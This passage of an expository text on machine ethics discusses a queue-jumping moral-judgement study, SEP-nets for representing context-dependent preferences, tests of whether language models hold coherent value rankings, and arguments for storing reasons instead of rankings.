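Sen thought economists should also ask people about their preferences. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* asked people for moral judgements about jumping a queue, which most people think is wrong but allow in some circumstances. Edmond Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. They randomly assigned each participant to scenarios in one of three settings, a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6).

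In each scenario, someone had a reason for going to the front of the queue, and participants said yes or no to whether this was acceptable. They also estimated how it would affect the queue as a whole, the first person in it, someone in the middle, the last person, and the queue-jumper, on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to 50 (a lot better off). They used the same scale to estimate the effect if everyone in that situation went to the front. Finally, they rated how likely the scenario was on any given day, from 0 to 100.

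| Setting | Reason for going to the front | Wants the main service? | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deli | Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | yes | 89% |
| Deli | Dropped a spoon and needs another | no | 85% |
| Deli | Wants more tap water with lunch | no | 56% |
| Deli | Has questions about a catering order for next week | no | 31% |
| Deli | Wants another soda | yes | 31% |
| Bathroom | Is about to vomit | yes | 86% |
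| Bathroom | Only needs to wash their hands | no | 46% |
| Airport | Has a flight in 20 minutes | yes | 59% |
| Airport | Has a flight in three hours | yes | 19% |

If people applied the rule "no queue-jumping" strictly, approval would be low in every case. The researchers considered a more flexible rule, which lets people go ahead if they don't want the main service others are queuing for. This rule explains the judgement about the spoon, but not those about the diabetic customer, who wants to buy something, or the catering questions, which most participants thought could wait.

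The researchers took the intermediate levels of approval as a first sign that people don't use a simple rule, though approval would also be divided if some participants applied one strict rule and some another. The estimates of harm are better evidence. The more harm people expected, the less likely they were to approve. Approval correlated most strongly with their answers about what would happen if everyone did the same. How much the queue-jumper gained made no detectable difference. Participants also judged airport cases differently from cases in the other two settings.

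Half of the participants estimated the effects before judging the scenarios, and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference to their judgements in any of the 25 scenarios. The researchers suggest that people had already considered the effects when they made their judgements. But people may instead have disapproved first and then given estimates that fitted their disapproval, and the correlations can't rule this out. The study measured what people consider acceptable, which may differ from what is right.

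### Why conditional preference networks needed extending

An ordinary CP-net contains only features that someone can have preferences about. This excludes facts that nobody in the study was choosing, such as whether the queue was at a deli or an airport, or why the other person was in a hurry. A CP-net can include these facts as parents of the judgement, but the judgement's table then needs a line for each combination of their values. The seven estimates alone, each with 101 possible whole-number answers, would require more than 100 trillion lines.

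The researchers therefore developed SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variable:

- *Scenario* variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason. They have no preferences attached.
- *Evaluation* variables are estimates of matters such as the harm to the last person in the queue. A function converts each estimate into a value between 0 and 1.
- *Preference* variables work as in a CP-net. The only one in this study was whether going to the front was acceptable.

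A SEP-net never compares outcomes from different scenarios, so it ranks each scenario's outcomes separately. This fits Rossi's definition of an ethical theory as a function from contexts to rankings. A direct link from the place to the judgement represents a quick rule, such as "not at airport security", while a path through the estimates represents working out whether an exception would do any harm.

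The researchers later tested how well SEP-nets predicted the participants' judgements. In the simplest version, each of a participant's estimates counts as a vote for or against going to the front, depending on what most people who gave similar estimates for the same scenario had decided. The majority vote is the prediction, and a tie goes to the more common judgement for that place. The researchers fitted the network to four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used once as the test.

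The network was right 78.7% of the time. XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, had the same accuracy, and two other standard methods reached 76.5% and 71.2%. All the standard methods used default settings, so tuning might have improved them. The SEP-net's main advantage is that a person can read it. A rough calculation from the approval rates suggests that always predicting the majority's judgement of a scenario would be right about 72% of the time. Knowing how a particular participant estimated the effects therefore adds about seven percentage points.

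In principle, SEP-nets can deal with exceptions that nobody has listed. If someone wanted to skip the deli queue to report a fire, low estimates of harm would count in favour of allowing it, even if no table mentioned fires. But the tested network interpreted estimates separately for each place and reason, so it could not judge a 26th scenario. A better test of moral flexibility would withhold every answer about one scenario and have the network predict those answers from the other 24.

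### Whether language models have consistent rankings

Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they can ask a person, so it is easier to check whether its answers fit any ranking. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that models choosing between pairs of outcomes had transitive preferences, and that larger models were more coherent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this claim by changing the outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B. A model that prefers the improved A to the original, the original A to B, and B to the improved A has circular preferences like those of Arrow's three voters.

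The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write three better and three worse versions of each of 146 outcomes from the earlier study. Human reviewers found that 35 of these sets needed revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked the order of the versions. In one test, it ranked all seven versions of an outcome, including the original, and the researchers kept a set only if this ranking exactly matched the intended one (a Kendall distance of zero). A hundred sets remained after all the checks.

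The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models to choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first half the time. Each of the 3,000 tests per model covered one set of versions and one alternative. A model passed a test if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows the percentage of tests each model passed with and without reasoning, which means working through a question before answering.

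| GPT-5.4 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the two larger ones without it. Larger models were not always more consistent, since Mini beat the larger Standard model both with and without reasoning. Even the best-performing model failed about a quarter of the tests.

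The test is strict, because a fall from 50% to 48% between two neighbouring versions counts as a failure. It is also lenient, because a model that always chose whichever option came first would choose every version half the time and pass every test, so Ajayi and colleagues also measured whether choices followed an upward trend. They distinguish coherent values from reasonable ones, and a model could pass every test with an appalling ranking.

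*The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) compared values instead of outcomes, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, which includes universalism, conformity and hedonism. It found circular preferences in nearly all the models tested, including Qwen-Plus, Gemini and Mistral, and concluded that the models were responding to the context instead of following a stable order of values. Some preferences were consistent, such as DeepSeek's for universalism.

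Someone can have circular preferences among values and still rank options consistently. A reasonable person might break a trivial promise to spare someone serious pain, cause slight pain to prevent a serious injustice, and accept a slight injustice to keep an important promise. If we record only the values, she puts kindness above promises, promises above fairness, and fairness above kindness. But if the options also specify how much is at stake, a single ranking can fit all three choices. The models' circular preferences are better evidence of incoherence when the stakes in each comparison are similar.

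The values behind a model's decisions may also differ from those in its explanations. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared short decisions about everyday dilemmas with longer answers containing five or ten arguments. The models included Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The correlation between the values in the two kinds of answer was low, although alignment training raised it. Designers who extracted a moral ranking from such a model would get different rankings from the two kinds of answer.

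### Reasons that a ranking leaves out

Even a consistent ranking that matches people's judgements may be no help in a new case. Suppose two of the delivery vehicle's designers both put driving fast past the school last, one because children cross the road there and the other because noise disturbs lessons. The company then fits the vehicle with a nearly silent motor. The second designer no longer has much reason to object to speed, but the first has more reason than before, because children are less likely to hear the vehicle coming. Their shared ranking contains neither reason, so it can't be used to decide which designer's judgement the vehicle should apply to the new case.

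Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object more generally that preferences do not adequately represent human values. Concepts such as cruelty and kindness both describe and evaluate an act, and a preference between two acts loses the description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A ranking could still record what such standards require in known cases, but judging a new case requires the standards themselves.

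In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) argues that looking at choices between given options misses an earlier and more important choice about what to look for. Someone who makes a witty remark has already decided to look for chances to be witty, which is how the remark became an option. Edelman calls such decisions attentional policies. Similarly, a driver who watches for children may notice that she could wait for a group to cross, an option that a list of roads and speeds leaves out.

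Not every attentional policy is a value in Edelman's sense. Watching the road to avoid a crash is a means to an end. Being honest with friends can be a value if a person judges that honesty is part of a good friendship, and not just a way to get help. To tell the two apart, Edelman suggests asking whether the person would drop the policy if the benefits came anyway, or would happily let a clone carry it out.

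Edelman applies this to Janet, who takes a miserable job. She says it is the only way to feed her children, but also that she believes in taking responsibility for her family. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, she would probably have considered a wide range of options. If she was desperate for any job that would feed the children, she would have considered a narrower range. He would count her choice as an expression of her values only in the first case. He proposes that economists and designers of recommendation systems treat only choices that express values as preferences.

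This distinction is useful for finding out what people care about, but it doesn't separate moral motives from others. Feeding one's children is a good moral reason to take a job, even if one takes it in desperation. A love of wit can be a value in Edelman's sense without having anything to do with morality. Edelman acknowledges that his method requires people to be more introspective and articulate than observing their choices does, and that its results are much harder to verify.

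### Virtue and equity

Greene and colleagues describe two ways a code of rules can fail. Applying a rule strictly may have an unacceptable result, or the rules may not cover a situation nobody foresaw. A ban on vehicles in a park illustrates both. Read literally, it keeps out an ambulance coming to help someone who has collapsed. It arguably doesn't apply to drones, which can disturb the peace as much as a motorcycle.

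Aristotle thought that a good judge needs the virtue of equity as well as a habit of following the law. Equity is the ability to correct a rule where it gives the wrong result and to supplement it where it has a gap. Greene and colleagues consider equity a key topic for building ethical agents, but their proposal for combining preferences and moral values doesn't provide it. They also warn that virtue is opaque and takes extensive training, and that there is no known criterion for what to teach.

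A ranking is easy to update after somebody has made a correction. Once the park's managers decide that ambulances may enter, they can rank letting the ambulance in above keeping it out. But the ambulance driver needs an answer before the managers meet. If she knows that the ban exists to keep visitors safe and the park quiet, she can work out that it shouldn't stop her. A ranking with ambulances still in the forbidden class would give her the wrong answer.

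### Storing reasons and generating rankings from them

Someone who favours rankings can reply that the agent should store the reasons, as in Dietrich and List's theory, and use them to rank its options once it learns what they are. The park's managers could list danger to visitors, noise and the chance to save a life, and give priority to saving a life. The agent would then rank letting the ambulance in above keeping it out, and banning the drone above allowing it, even if the list didn't include whether something is a vehicle.

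An agent of this kind would store:

- the properties that count as reasons, and the contexts in which they count
- a method for recognising or estimating those properties, such as how much danger a silent vehicle poses to children
- a rule for weighing sets of properties against each other
- people's past judgements, for testing the rankings that the other items produce.

The vehicle's two designers would then have different entries from the start, one for danger to children and one for noise. Their rankings would agree while the motor was loud and differ after the company replaced it. This disagreement would usefully show the company that it had to decide which reason mattered, or how to weigh them if both did. Attentional policies could be included as instructions about where to search for further options.

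The rule for weighing properties is itself a ranking, but of sets of reasons rather than options. With twenty properties that an option may have or lack, there are over a million sets to rank, so designers would still need a compact notation such as soft constraints or CP-nets. They would still use the mathematics of rankings, but would apply it to reasons and derive the ranking of options from the result.

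Writing the list of reasons is harder than using it. People can misjudge their own motives, and a language model's arguments may not match its decisions. Designers could check a proposed list by generating rankings for cases they had not used to write it and comparing them with people's judgements. In the queue study, for example, a list based on the deli and bathroom scenarios should also predict what people think about a passenger with a flight in 20 minutes. If the prediction were wrong, the designers would need to find out whether they had weighed a reason wrongly or left one out.

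A list can also leave out a reason because the situation that makes it relevant has never arisen. If the park's managers had listed only danger and noise, a silent drone would pass both tests while filming people who wanted to be left alone. An equitable judge would recognise privacy as a reason and add it to the list. The agent can't do this by generating a ranking from the existing reasons, so it would also need a way to recognise new ones, or a person to ask.
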